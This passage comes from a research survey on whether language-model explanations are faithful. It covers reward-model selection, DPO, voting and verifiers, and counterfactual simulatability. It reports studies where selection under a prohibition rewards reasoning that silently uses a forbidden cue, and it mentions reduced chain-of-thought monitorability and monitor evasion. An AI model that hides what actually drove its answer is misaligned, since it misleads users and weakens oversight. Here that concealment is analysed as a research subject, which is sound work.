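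Ratings of acceptability and usefulness also don't show whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose two models both call the Lakeview Grand review deceptive, one because of the hotel's name and the other because the review lacks detail. If both write the same explanation, citing the lack of detail, a reader has to give the two texts the same score, although only the second model's is faithful. Choosing explanations by readers' scores improves faithfulness only to the extent that models decide for the reasons people find convincing.

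### How a prohibition rewards concealment

A reward model has the same limitation, since its score depends only on the prompt and the response. Ferreira and colleagues studied prompts that forbid the model to use a cue, which is a part of the prompt that points to a particular answer. A reward model can penalise a response that mentions using the cue, but it can't detect use of the cue that the response doesn't mention.

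They first tested the reward model by itself. For each of 200 maths problems, with the solution in the prompt, they had a large Llama model write a wrong response, a correct one that said it had used the solution, and a correct one that didn't mention the solution. Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, then scored all three. Both correct responses scored well when the prompt gave no instruction about the solutions. When the prompt included the sentence "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK", the correct response that mentioned using the solution scored much lower, while the one that didn't mention it still scored high.

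The two correct responses amount to two explanations of one answer, so this test also shows how selection would work with the answer fixed. Under the prohibition, the reward model would score silence higher than an honest admission. Without it, the two scored about the same, so selection wouldn't have encouraged honesty either.

### The two tasks

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote its reasoning before its answer, so they are a case of joint selection.

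In the maths task, Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt contains a "math book" with three problems, including the one the model has to solve, and worked solutions to that problem and one other. The prompt also includes an instruction not to use the solutions. For comparison, Ferreira and colleagues prepared a counterfactual prompt, which is identical except that the cue is removed. In Math Book, they did this by replacing the solution to the model's problem with the solution to a different problem.

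One problem is to find how long a patient needs to take five tablets at 15-minute intervals. Without the solution, Llama multiplied 5 by 15 and answered 75 minutes, which is wrong because the first tablet is taken at the start. With the solution in the prompt, it began the same way but then wrote that the last tablet comes at 60 minutes and listed the times of the others, as the solution does. It gave the right answer without mentioning the math book.

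In the second task, BiasQA, the model chooses between a male and a female pronoun for a sentence about someone in a named profession. The prompt includes an instruction not to rely on gender stereotypes about jobs. The profession is the cue, and the counterfactual prompt replaces it with a neutral word such as "person". In one example, a file clerk thanks a customer for a chance to help. Llama chose "her" for the clerk and called it the most neutral option, but it chose "him" when "person" replaced "file clerk".

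The acknowledgement rate is the percentage of responses whose reasoning states that the model relied on the cue. A larger Llama model classified the responses, and Ferreira and colleagues checked its classifications against 100 responses per task that they had labelled by hand. The classifications matched their labels 95% of the time on Math Book but only 79% on BiasQA, where the larger model often found stereotyping that wasn't there.

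### What best-of-16 changed

The table shows the results for a single response and for the best of 16 according to the 27-billion-parameter reward model.

| Percentage of responses | n = 1 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct, with the solution in the prompt | 75.2 | 93.6 |
| Math Book: correct, without it | 56.4 | 78.6 |
| Math Book: acknowledges the solution | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| BiasQA: stereotyped, with the profession in the prompt | 56.7 | 72.4 |
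| BiasQA: stereotyped, without it | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| BiasQA: acknowledges a stereotype | 23.3 | 30.3 |

Much of the concealment existed before any selection. The solution raised the accuracy of a single response by 18.8 points, but only 2.7% of responses acknowledged it.

Selection raised maths accuracy more when the prompt had no solution to copy, from 56.4% to 78.6%, because the reward model is good at recognising correct maths. The accuracy gap between prompts with and without a solution narrowed from 18.8 points to 15.0, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show that selection increased reliance on the solution.

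However, accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a gap measured in points tends to shrink as both figures rise. The share of errors eliminated by having the solution grew instead, from 43% for a single response to 70% for the best of 16. These results therefore don't show whether selection made the answers depend more or less on the solution.

The fall in acknowledgement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because with 254 test problems it amounts to two or three responses. Ferreira and colleagues report uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.8 points for the two rates. But the rate also fell with a second reward model and with a smaller Llama model. Scoring based only on correctness should have raised the rate, because responses that mention the solution will usually be correct. If all such responses are correct, the rate would have risen to about 3.4%.

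BiasQA offers stronger evidence that selection can increase a cue's influence. When the prompt included the profession, selection raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. Without the profession, the share stayed near 50%, so the gap between the two prompts grew from 7.6 points to 20.9. A gain in accuracy can't explain this change, because neither pronoun is the correct answer.

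The profession can affect the outcome both when Llama writes the responses and when the reward model ranks them. Going from one sample to 16 doesn't change how Llama writes, so the additional 13.3 points of stereotyping come from the reward model's ranking, which Llama can't describe in its reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues call the pattern "CoT hacking" (CoT is chain of thought), but in best-of-n the language model hasn't learned to deceive anyone.

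Acknowledgement in BiasQA also rose, by 7 points, less than the 15.7-point rise in stereotyped answers. Ferreira and colleagues take this as a sign of less reliable explanations. The comparison is difficult because the judge reported stereotyping in 9.8% of single responses even when no profession was mentioned. Subtracting the rates without the profession leaves 13.5 points of additional acknowledgement for one sample and 22.2 for the best of 16, slightly more than the 20.9 points of additional stereotyping. Even so, some responses could acknowledge a stereotype that made no difference while others follow one without saying so. Checking for this requires comparing the responses question by question.

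### Counting unfaithful explanations one at a time

For that comparison, Ferreira and colleagues count an explanation as unfaithful if it meets three conditions:

1. With the cue in the prompt, the answer is the correct one in Math Book or the stereotyped one in BiasQA.
2. Without the cue, the model gives a different answer.
3. The explanation doesn't acknowledge the cue.

The share of unfaithful explanations rose steadily with n in both tasks and with both reward models.

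In Math Book, the measure is flawed because it would rise with n even if the cue had no effect. It compares the best of n responses generated with the cue to a random one of 16 generated without it. As n grows, the best-of-n response becomes more accurate but the random one doesn't, so the two disagree more often.

The results without the solution in the prompt show how large this effect is. The best of 16 responses is correct for 78.6% of problems and a random response for 56.4%, so for at least 22.2% of problems the selected response is right while the random one is wrong. Applying the same measure to these two responses would count all those explanations as unfaithful, although the prompt contained no solution for them to hide. Comparing the best of n responses with the solution in the prompt to the best of n without it would remove the problem.

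BiasQA has a different flaw, which is that it would count some explanations as unfaithful even if the model picked pronouns by coin toss. Such a model would give the stereotyped answer with the profession and the other answer without it in a quarter of all pairs. But this error is about the same for every n, because selection hardly changes the share of stereotyped answers when the profession is absent. The rise with n is therefore probably real.

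### Giving the reward model more information

When the cue seems to have changed an answer, Ferreira and colleagues' remedy is to add a disclaimer to the response before the reward model scores it. To check whether the cue mattered, they draw one response to the counterfactual prompt for each original response and compare the two answers. In Math Book, the disclaimer is "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The reward model can then penalise the response as if the original had included that acknowledgement. An illustration on their poster shows the score of a correct answer falling from 0.85 to 0.02.

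They tried two rules for adding the disclaimer. Strategy D adds it whenever the answers with and without the cue differ. Strategy C adds it only when the cue points to the answer given with the cue and not to the one given without it. Only Strategy C requires knowing which answer the cue points to. The table shows the best of 16 under each rule and how much of the gap to the cue-free prompt it closed.

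| Selection | Math Book, correct | Gap closed | BiasQA, stereotyped | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 93.6% | – | 72.4% | – |
| Strategy D | 92.3% | 9% | 65.7% | 32% |
| Strategy C | 87.5% | 41% | 57.5% | 71% |
| No cue in the prompt | 78.6% | 100% | 51.5% | 100% |

The main text of the version Ferreira and colleagues published in 2026 labels both sets of percentages as strategy C, but the scores in its appendix show that the 9% and 32% belong to strategy D.

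Suppose the right answer to a maths problem is E and the response without the solution gives B. Strategy D adds the disclaimer even to a response that gives C as its answer, which can't have been copied from a solution that gives E. The disclaimer then penalises wrong answers along with the right one and does little to change their order. Strategy C does better because it marks only the responses that answer E.

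The disclaimer is useful only if it depends on the comparison. When Ferreira and colleagues added it to every response, it did little to close the gap. The remedy requires no new training, and they describe the overhead as minimal, but it does require sampling responses to a second prompt. This can double the number of generations if the developer draws 16 for each prompt.

Strategy C can also penalise answers that the model reached without using the solution. If the model can solve a problem without help half the time, half of its correct responses will get the disclaimer only because their counterparts without the solution happened to be wrong. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and the smaller of the two reward models, strategy C reduced maths accuracy to 71.4%, about the same as the 71.7% without the solution. By this measure, the strategy closed the whole gap, but the model may have reached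 some of the lost answers on its own.

Strategy C barely changed how often explanations acknowledged the cue. In Math Book, 1.8% of the responses it selected acknowledged the solution, compared with 1.7% under ordinary selection. In BiasQA, the figure was 29.0%, compared with 30.3%. Strategy C reduces the number of unfaithful explanations mainly by choosing answers that depend less on the cue. This helps a developer who wants the model to obey the instruction, but not a user who wants to know why the model gave its answer.

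It would help even less if the answer were already fixed. The disclaimer depends on the answers, not on the reasoning, so every explanation of the same answer would be equally likely to receive it. A developer could instead use the comparison to prefer explanations that mention the cue whenever removing it changes the answer. That would reward faithfulness directly, at least about this one cue. But a judge would have to identify which explanations mention the cue during selection, and Ferreira and colleagues avoided using their judge that way so that no model could learn to exploit its weaknesses.

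Such a scorer would often have no suitable response to choose. If 2.7% of responses acknowledge the solution, a set of 16 contains one that does for at most about 35% of problems. The true share is probably lower, because these responses are likely to cluster on particular problems.

### Training on the reward model's rankings

Ferreira and colleagues also used the reward models to build DPO training data, pairing the highest-scoring of ten responses with the lowest-scoring. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations for the same three conditions when the trained model always picks the most likely next token. The responses with and without the cue are both single outputs here, so this comparison avoids the flaw in the best-of-n version.

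| Model | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| 27-billion-parameter reward model | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| The same with strategy D | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| The same with strategy C | 23.6 | 12.3 |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 25.7 | 13.2 |
| The same with strategy D | 24.5 | 8.0 |
| The same with strategy C | 22.8 | 7.4 |

The larger reward model produced the largest increase, from 13.7% to 20.8% on BiasQA. The smaller one barely changed the BiasQA figure, so training on a reward model's rankings doesn't always make explanations less faithful, and the choice of reward model can matter as much as the method. Both strategies brought the BiasQA figure below its starting point. On Math Book they made little difference, and strategy D with the larger reward model didn't help.

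Unlike best-of-n, DPO changes how the model writes, so it can teach the model new justifications. One BiasQA sentence describes a dental assistant explaining a procedure to a patient. After DPO with an ordinary reward model, Llama chose "she" and claimed that "she" is increasingly the default pronoun in English. Before DPO, when the sentence said "person" instead, Llama chose "he" and justified it as the traditional default.

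Training also changed the acknowledgement rates, but did not always lower them. In Math Book the rate rose from 1.6% to over 4% with both reward models, while best-of-n had lowered it. In BiasQA with the smaller reward model, the rate fell from 26.3% to 15.1%. It fell by about as much when the prompt named no profession, from 14.3% to 3.9%, so the trained model may have discussed gender less whether or not a stereotype was at work, rather than learned to hide the stereotype.

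*CRoS* (2026) reports a related result from training with rewards, using prompts that contain four kinds of hint. Rewarding only the outcome reduced the average share of responses that honestly acknowledged a hint from 20.2% to 18.8%, though the share rose for one kind of hint. When the reward also depended on whether the reasoning causally affects the answer, the average rose to 34.0%. Scoring the role of the reasoning can therefore increase admissions, although about two thirds of responses still didn't honestly acknowledge the hint.

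### The need for a known cue

To use Ferreira and colleagues' remedy, a developer has to know which cue to remove. The researchers already knew the cue because they had put it in the prompt or, for the professions task, chosen a dataset built around it. They tested only these two tasks, apart from a preliminary trial in which they gave 300 questions about software to the models trained on Math Book. In that trial, strategy C reduced the accuracy gap in three of four comparisons, mostly by small amounts, and acknowledgement rates stayed about the same.

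Removing the cue also has to leave everything else intact. In the hotel example, a developer who suspects that the name influences the verdict can replace "the Lakeview Grand Hotel in Chicago" with "the hotel", which changes little else. Testing whether missing detail matters is harder, because the developer would have to add details to the review. That would make it longer and might change its tone, so a different verdict wouldn't show that the lack of detail caused the first one.

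Ferreira and colleagues suggest automating the process. One language model would search each prompt for attributes on a prepared list, such as a person's gender or profession, and another would rewrite the prompt without them. Someone would still have to write the list, and the method would miss any influence left off it.

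## Selecting reasoning that also decides the answer

When a model reasons before it answers, choosing one of its responses means choosing both the reasoning and the answer. Developers do this mainly to get more correct answers, so most of the research measures accuracy. Better accuracy is weak evidence that the selected reasoning is valid, and even weaker evidence that it is faithful.

### Voting on the answer

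Majority voting doesn't score the chains of thought at all. The developer samples N chains, extracts the final answer from each and returns the answer a that maximizes

Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

Here aᵢ is the answer of chain i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. The Google team that introduced the method in 2022 called it self-consistency, although it compares the answers of different chains, not an explanation with its own answer. On the GSM8K maths problems, a vote among 40 chains raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*

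Voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives most often. If a question has two possible answers and 60% of chains reach the right one, a vote among five chains is right 68% of the time. If only 40% of chains reach it, the vote is right 32% of the time, and adding more chains lowers that further.

A vote also doesn't determine which chain to show. If 12 of 20 chains end in the winning answer, one picked at random from those 12 is on average no more faithful than the other 11.

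### Scoring each chain

A verifier is a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, describe the usual way to train one. The developer samples solutions to questions with known answers, labels each solution by whether its final answer is right, and trains the verifier to predict the label. If yᵢ is the label of solution i (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and pᵢ is the verifier's estimate, training minimizes

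−(1/M) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

over M training solutions. In best-of-n selection, the verifier's estimate serves as the score.

Other scorers use the probabilities that the model computes anyway, so they need no training. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal, averaged over the response:

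self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log( V × pᵢ(j) )

The response has n tokens, the vocabulary has V, and pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at step i. If all tokens are equally likely, the score is zero. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08.

Kang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of maths and code-reasoning problems. Average accuracy was 47.9% for a single response, 52.7% for the response with the highest self-certainty and 56.2% for majority voting. They then combined the two methods by ranking the N responses by self-certainty and giving the response at rank r a weight of

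(N − r + 1)ᵖ votes

for its answer. At p = 0 this is ordinary majority voting, and at very high values of p only the top response counts. The best setting reached 56.5%, so self-certainty added less than half a point to plain voting. It is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where every response is different and a vote is impossible.

Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, score a chain by how likely the model was to write its reasoning r for the question x, and how likely the answer y is after that reasoning:

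score = log p(r | x) + log p(y | x, r, instruction)

The instruction, inserted after the reasoning, tells the model to give its final answer. The second term resembles PEX, which also measures how confident the model is in an answer after reading an explanation. The first term favours short chains, because every token adds a negative number to the sum. For Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-ranked chains averaged 16 sentences and the lowest-ranked 65. But brevity can't fully explain the method's success, since a version that corrects for length gave similar results.

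In 20 of 25 comparisons, PiCSAR with six samples per question beat other training-free methods that used 16 or 32. It also did well with models trained to write long chains of thought. With PiCSAR, one of these models solved 61.1% of the problems in AIME 2024, a maths competition, compared with 47.8% with majority voting. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is four problems.

Part of PiCSAR's lead over voting may come from a weak baseline. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Leang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.1% with a vote among 32 chains and 53.9% with PiCSAR. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reports 60.7% for the same model and problems with voting alone. That study used 128 samples and a different setup, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap of about ten points between the two voting results is large.

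Leang and colleagues also found that another model, even a much smaller one, can compute the answer term with little loss of accuracy. They conclude that this term measures how well the reasoning supports the answer. Such a measure helps to find right answers, but because it is nearly the same for every model, it can reveal little about how a particular model reached its answer.

### Two scorers, two chains

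Suppose a model is asked how many posts a 12-metre fence has if there is a post every 3 metres, including one at each end. The right answer is five. The model writes five chains of reasoning, which get these scores, invented for this example.

| Chain | Answer | Verifier | Log-probability of reasoning | Log-probability of answer | PiCSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "12 ÷ 3 = 4." | 4 | 0.55 | −4.0 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
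| B: "12 ÷ 3 = 4 gaps, and there is one more post than gaps." | 5 | 0.80 | −9.0 | −0.1 | −9.1 |
| C: "The posts are at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 metres." | 5 | 0.75 | −8.0 | −0.3 | −8.3 |
| D: "12 ÷ 3 = 4, plus one post for the gate." | 5 | 0.90 | −11.0 | −0.2 | −11.2 |
| E: "Each post covers 3 metres, and 12 ÷ 3 = 4." | 4 | 0.40 | −7.0 | −0.1 | −7.1 |

The verifier ranks D first, so the user gets the answer five. PiCSAR ranks A first because A is short and the model was likely to write it, so the user gets four. Majority voting returns five but doesn't choose between B, C and D.

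Chain D reaches the right number but relies on a made-up gate. A verifier trained on labels that depended only on final answers can easily rank such a chain first, because every chain that ended in the right answer was labeled correct.

### Voting among the winners

With an imperfect scorer, the answer from best-of-n can depend heavily on which samples happen to turn up. Rakhsha and colleagues estimated how often the best of 64 responses would be right on each of 500 maths questions. For about 175 of them the probability was between 10% and 90%, so another 64 samples could easily have produced a different answer. Their method looks for the answer that best-of-n would give most often:

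1. Sample N responses and score each one with a reward model.
2. Draw m of them at random, with replacement, and record the answer of the one with the highest score.
3. Repeat the draw about 10,000 times.
4. Return the answer recorded most often.

The draws reuse existing responses and scores, so they cost almost nothing.

Suppose the verifier in the fence example had overrated chain A at 0.95. Best-of-5 would then return four. With m = 2, chain A wins 36% of the draws, D 28%, B 20%, C 12% and E 4%, so the method returns five, which gets 60% of the draws to four's 40%. But m has to be well below N. With m = 5, chain A would win the 67% of draws that included it, and the method would also return four. Rakhsha and colleagues choose m automatically, though using the square root of N works about as well.

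Majority of the Bests was more accurate than best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of model, reward model and question set. With 128 responses from Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, best-of-n reached 64.0%, majority voting 66.4% and Majority of the Bests 70.0%. A simpler method, adding up the rewards of all responses with the same answer, reached 67.5%. With Llama-3.1-8B and another reward model, the simpler method matched Majority of the Bests at 62.9%.

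### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Chains like D are common in at least some settings. Kawabata and Sugawara had Llama-2 7B answer the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, and 59% of its solutions had the right answer. GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged only 19% of these, or about 11% of all solutions, to have a valid rationale. GPT-4's verdicts on 100 rationales agreed fairly well with the researchers' own, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

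Guessing could explain much of this result. A model that knew the answer to 18% of the questions and tossed a coin for the rest would also be right 59% of the time, and about 70% of its right answers would be lucky guesses. Kawabata and Sugawara expect the problem to be smaller in tasks such as DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, where flawed reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

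The 19% is a measure of validity, so it doesn't show how many rationales were faithful.

Kawabata and Sugawara developed REPS (Rationale Enhancement through Pairwise Selection) to train verifiers that recognize valid reasoning. For each training question, they keep eight solutions with the right answer. The model that wrote the solutions then compares their rationales in a knockout tournament. It judges each pair five times, and the rationale with more wins advances. The order within the pair alternates because models tend to favour a particular position. The winning rationale becomes a positive example for training the verifier. The tournament doesn't affect the answer, since all eight solutions agree, but the trained verifier ranks whole solutions and so does affect it.

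The table compares an ordinary verifier with one trained using REPS. In the test of rationales, the verifiers chose among five solutions to each question. One was valid, two had the right answer but an invalid rationale, and two had the wrong answer, so a random choice would find the valid one 20% of the time. The accuracy figures come from a separate test in which the verifiers chose among five ordinary samples.

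| Questions | Valid rationale chosen, ordinary | Valid rationale chosen, REPS | Right answer, ordinary | Right answer, REPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 30.13% | 38.96% | 67.10% | 67.25% |
| ARC-Challenge | 38.90% | 53.05% | 52.40% | 54.75% |
| DROP | 36.02% | 40.90% | 45.80% | 46.90% |

REPS made the verifiers better at finding valid rationales, but they still missed the valid one on 61% of StrategyQA questions. Accuracy on StrategyQA barely changed, so a developer who measured only accuracy would not have noticed the improvement. The quality of the training rationales also matters. When Kawabata and Sugawara instead made positive examples by correcting only the final answer in wrong solutions, the resulting verifier chose valid rationales about as often as chance.

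More selection made the results worse. As the tournament grew from 4 candidates to 64 and the number of judgements per pair rose from 3 to 20, the verifiers chose valid rationales less often and the winning rationales grew longer. The judging model seems biased towards longer rationales, and more rounds give that bias more chances to decide the winner. This is the overoptimization that theory predicts for a scorer whose errors are concentrated among its highest scores.

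### Voting and faithfulness in four models

Mehta asked whether taking more samples also makes reasoning more faithful. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Google's Gemini-3-flash on 100 GSM8K problems. Each model wrote 1, 5 or 20 reasoning chains per problem at a temperature of 0.7, and a majority vote decided the answer.

Mehta measured faithfulness with an early-answering probe. The model gets the same problem at temperature zero and is told to give only the final number. If this early answer differs from a chain's answer, the chain scores 1, because the reasoning apparently changed the answer. If the two match, the chain scores 0, because the model may have written the reasoning to justify an answer it would have given anyway. The table shows the vote's accuracy and the chains' average score.

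| Model | Accuracy, N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 20 | Probe score, N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 0.270 | 0.891 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 0.440 | 0.476 | 0.541 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.0% | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.217 |

Mehta concludes that the effect of sampling on faithfulness depends on the model, and suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several chains.

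The probe measures something narrower than faithfulness because it does not check the text of a chain. In the fence example, B, C and D would all get the same score, although one of them includes a made-up gate. A chain also scores 0 whenever the model could have reached the same answer without it, even if the model used it. DeepSeek's chains were right 98% of the time and matched the early answer 56% of the time, so the model solved between 54% and 58% of the problems without writing any reasoning. Its score of 0.44 mostly reflects that ability.

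Models that get better at answering directly will therefore score lower on this probe, even if their written reasoning is as accurate as before. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that base models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Results from older models may also not carry over to newer ones for other reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). However, OpenAI's evidence that such models can evade monitors came largely from tests that instructed them to do so.

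### Why more samples can't explain Claude's jump

Claude's probe score rose from 0.270 with one chain to 0.891 with five. Let s be the probability that a single chain for some problem gives a different answer from the early one. All N chains are independent samples from the same prompt, so the expected average score is

(1/N) × (s + s + … + s) = (1/N) × N × s = s

for every N. Taking more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it in either direction. Nor can Claude overthink in response to N, because each request contains only the problem and the model has no information about the other chains.

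Chance can't explain the increase of 0.62 either, because a score of 0.27 from 100 single chains has a standard error of about 0.044.

The figures for Claude also contradict each other. At N = 1, 78% of the chains were right and 73% matched the early answer, so the early answers must have been right on at least 51% of the problems. At N = 5, only 10.9% of the chains matched. If 78% of these chains were right, the early answers were right on at most 33% of the problems (10.9% plus the 22% where the chain was wrong). But the early answers shouldn't depend on N, since the problems and the prompt were the same and the temperature was zero. The contradiction remains even if the score refers to the majority answers, of which 74.3% were right.

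Something must have changed in how the responses were collected or processed. An accuracy of 74.3% is impossible with exactly 100 problems, so some of Claude's results are probably missing. If a probe request failed and returned no number, the software might have counted that as a changed answer, which would raise the score. Mehta has released the code and data, so other researchers can check this guess.

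The smaller changes are also less certain than they look. For a score of 0.27 from 100 chains, a 95% interval is about 0.18 to 0.36, but Mehta reports 0.23 to 0.31. DeepSeek's rise from 0.440 to 0.541, which the study reports as statistically significant, is about as large as the margin of error on the 0.440.

Accuracy, unlike the average probe score, can change with N, because the vote can produce a different answer from a single chain. GPT-5.2's accuracy, for example, rose from 78% to 90%. Claude's decline was well within the range of chance (p = 0.58). As evidence of overthinking, Mehta notes that a vote among 20 chains got 23% of Claude's "easy" problems wrong. However, a problem counted as easy if a single chain had solved it, and some of those chains were lucky, so a second single chain would also have failed on some of these problems.

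### An experiment that would answer the question

Whether selection improves faithfulness depends on the chain the user sees, not on the average across all chains. A better experiment could run as follows.

1. Generate one pool of perhaps 100 chains per problem and draw the samples for every N from it, so that all conditions use the same chains.
2. For each N, apply the selection rule to many random subsets of the pool and record the selected chain. For majority voting, fix a rule for picking one of the winning chains.
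3. Test each selected chain for faithfulness, and do the same for a random chain from the pool that has the same answer.
4. Treat failed requests as missing data, not as changed answers.

The quantity of interest is then

gain at N = average faithfulness of selected chains − average faithfulness of random chains with the same answers

This separates the choice of explanation from the choice of answer. Suppose a model's early answer to the fence problem is four, and 60% of its chains end in five while the rest end in four. A single chain's answer differs from the early answer 60% of the time, and the majority answer of five chains differs 68% of the time. The probe score of the selected answer rises with N here, but no explanation has become more faithful. The gain as defined above would be zero, as it always is when a developer takes a majority vote and then shows a random chain that gave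 the winning answer.

The early-answering probe gives all chains with the same answer the same score, so it can't measure this gain for any scorer. The experiment needs a test that depends on the chain's text. One option is to change a step in the chain, such as the number of gaps in chain B, and have the model continue from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on that step. Some models may correct the error, so the test should include several kinds of change. Mehta lists inserted mistakes, paraphrases and meaningless filler text as alternatives to early answering.

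The researchers would also have to calculate uncertainty by resampling problems rather than individual chains. Sampling a hundred chains for one problem gives a precise result for that problem but little information about other problems.

### What the chosen chain explains

Suppose the verifier selects chain D, and the user asks why the answer is five. At best, D accurately describes how the model got to five in that one sample. But if the developer had used PiCSAR on the same five chains, the answer would have been four. The user got five because the model wrote D and because the verifier selected it, and D can explain only the first of these causes.

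The scorer's part can be measured. Let P(a) be the share of the model's chains that reach answer a, and w(a) the factor by which selection raises or lowers that share. After selection, the odds of answer a against answer b are

[ P(a) / P(b) ] × [ w(a) / w(b) ]

The first ratio comes from the model and the second from the scorer. In Ferreira and colleagues' pronoun task, the odds of a stereotyped answer were 1.3 to 1 for a single response and 2.6 to 1 for the best of 16, so selecting with the reward model doubled them.

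The chains are compared only after the model has written all of them, so none of them can reflect the comparison. This is true even of PiCSAR and self-certainty, which use the model's own probabilities and so arguably make the answer entirely the model's. The user still doesn't learn that a chain was selected because it was short or because the model was confident.

With majority voting, the answer is 5 because three of the five chains agreed on it. Each of those chains explains only one vote, and the three may have reached 5 for different reasons. An accurate explanation of the result would have to include the vote count.

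Developers can choose the answer by a vote among the sampled chains and then rank only the chains that reach it, so that the choice of explanation doesn't affect the answer. They could also tell the user how many chains reached that answer and which scorer they used to select the one shown.

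## Testing whether explanations predict the model's behaviour

If an explanation correctly states why a model gave an answer, it should help a reader predict how the model will answer a slightly different question. Counterfactual simulatability measures how much an explanation improves the accuracy of such predictions. Unlike a crowdworker's rating or a reward model's score, it checks the explanation against the model's behaviour.

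### Predicting answers to changed questions

The test needs an observer, who can be a person or a second language model.

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A tester prepares changed versions of the question, called counterfactuals.
3. The observer sees the question, the model's answer and a counterfactual, and predicts how the model will answer the counterfactual.
4. The observer predicts again after reading the explanation.
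5. The model answers the counterfactual, and the tester compares both predictions with that answer.

The observer has to predict the model's answer even if it is wrong.

In the hotel example, the verdict "deceptive" depended on the hotel's name. The table shows invented examples of what an observer might predict for four edited reviews.

| Edit to the review | Model's verdict | No explanation | Missing detail | Positive tone | Hotel name |
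|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the hotel's name | truthful | deceptive | deceptive | deceptive | truthful |
| Describe the room and breakfast | deceptive | deceptive | truthful | deceptive | deceptive |
| Name a different hotel | deceptive | deceptive | deceptive | deceptive | deceptive |
| Tone down the praise | deceptive | deceptive | deceptive | truthful | deceptive |
| **Correct predictions** | | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

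Readers found the explanation about missing detail the most persuasive, but an observer given it predicts the model's behaviour less accurately than an observer given no explanation. Ranking by simulatability would select the explanation about the hotel's name instead.

An observer who is usually right without help has little room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible and call the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

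NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

An NSG of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative value means it makes the predictions less accurate. In the example, the hotel-name explanation scores (1 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 1 and the other two score −1. With only four edits, a single prediction changes the NSG by 1, so a reliable estimate requires many more edits.

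### How much models' explanations help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions described people or situations using a few features. The models had to predict, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, or choose which pedestrians a car should spare. Each counterfactual was another case from the same dataset, differing from the original in at most two features. This avoids the nonsensical inputs that inserting random words can create. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions, with five language models as observers.

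Every model's explanations raised the observers' average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. This is an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%, so observers made about a third fewer errors with the most helpful explanations. NSG also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% across models for diagnosing diabetes but only 6.0% for the pedestrian dilemmas.

No explanation could have brought NSG to 100%, because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Mayne and colleagues estimated the ceiling for two models by sampling their answers repeatedly and assuming that an observer always predicted the most common one. The ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which had a measured NSG of 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, which had a measured NSG of 34.9%. Random variation in the answers therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

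Some explanations were much worse than average. Depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction for 6% to 15% of counterfactuals. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

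A developer can't learn from this experiment whether a second sample would have been less misleading, because each model wrote only one explanation per question.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

Any sensible explanation might help observers, whichever model wrote it, because it contains useful information about heart disease or employment. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the three strongest models in each family.

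| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
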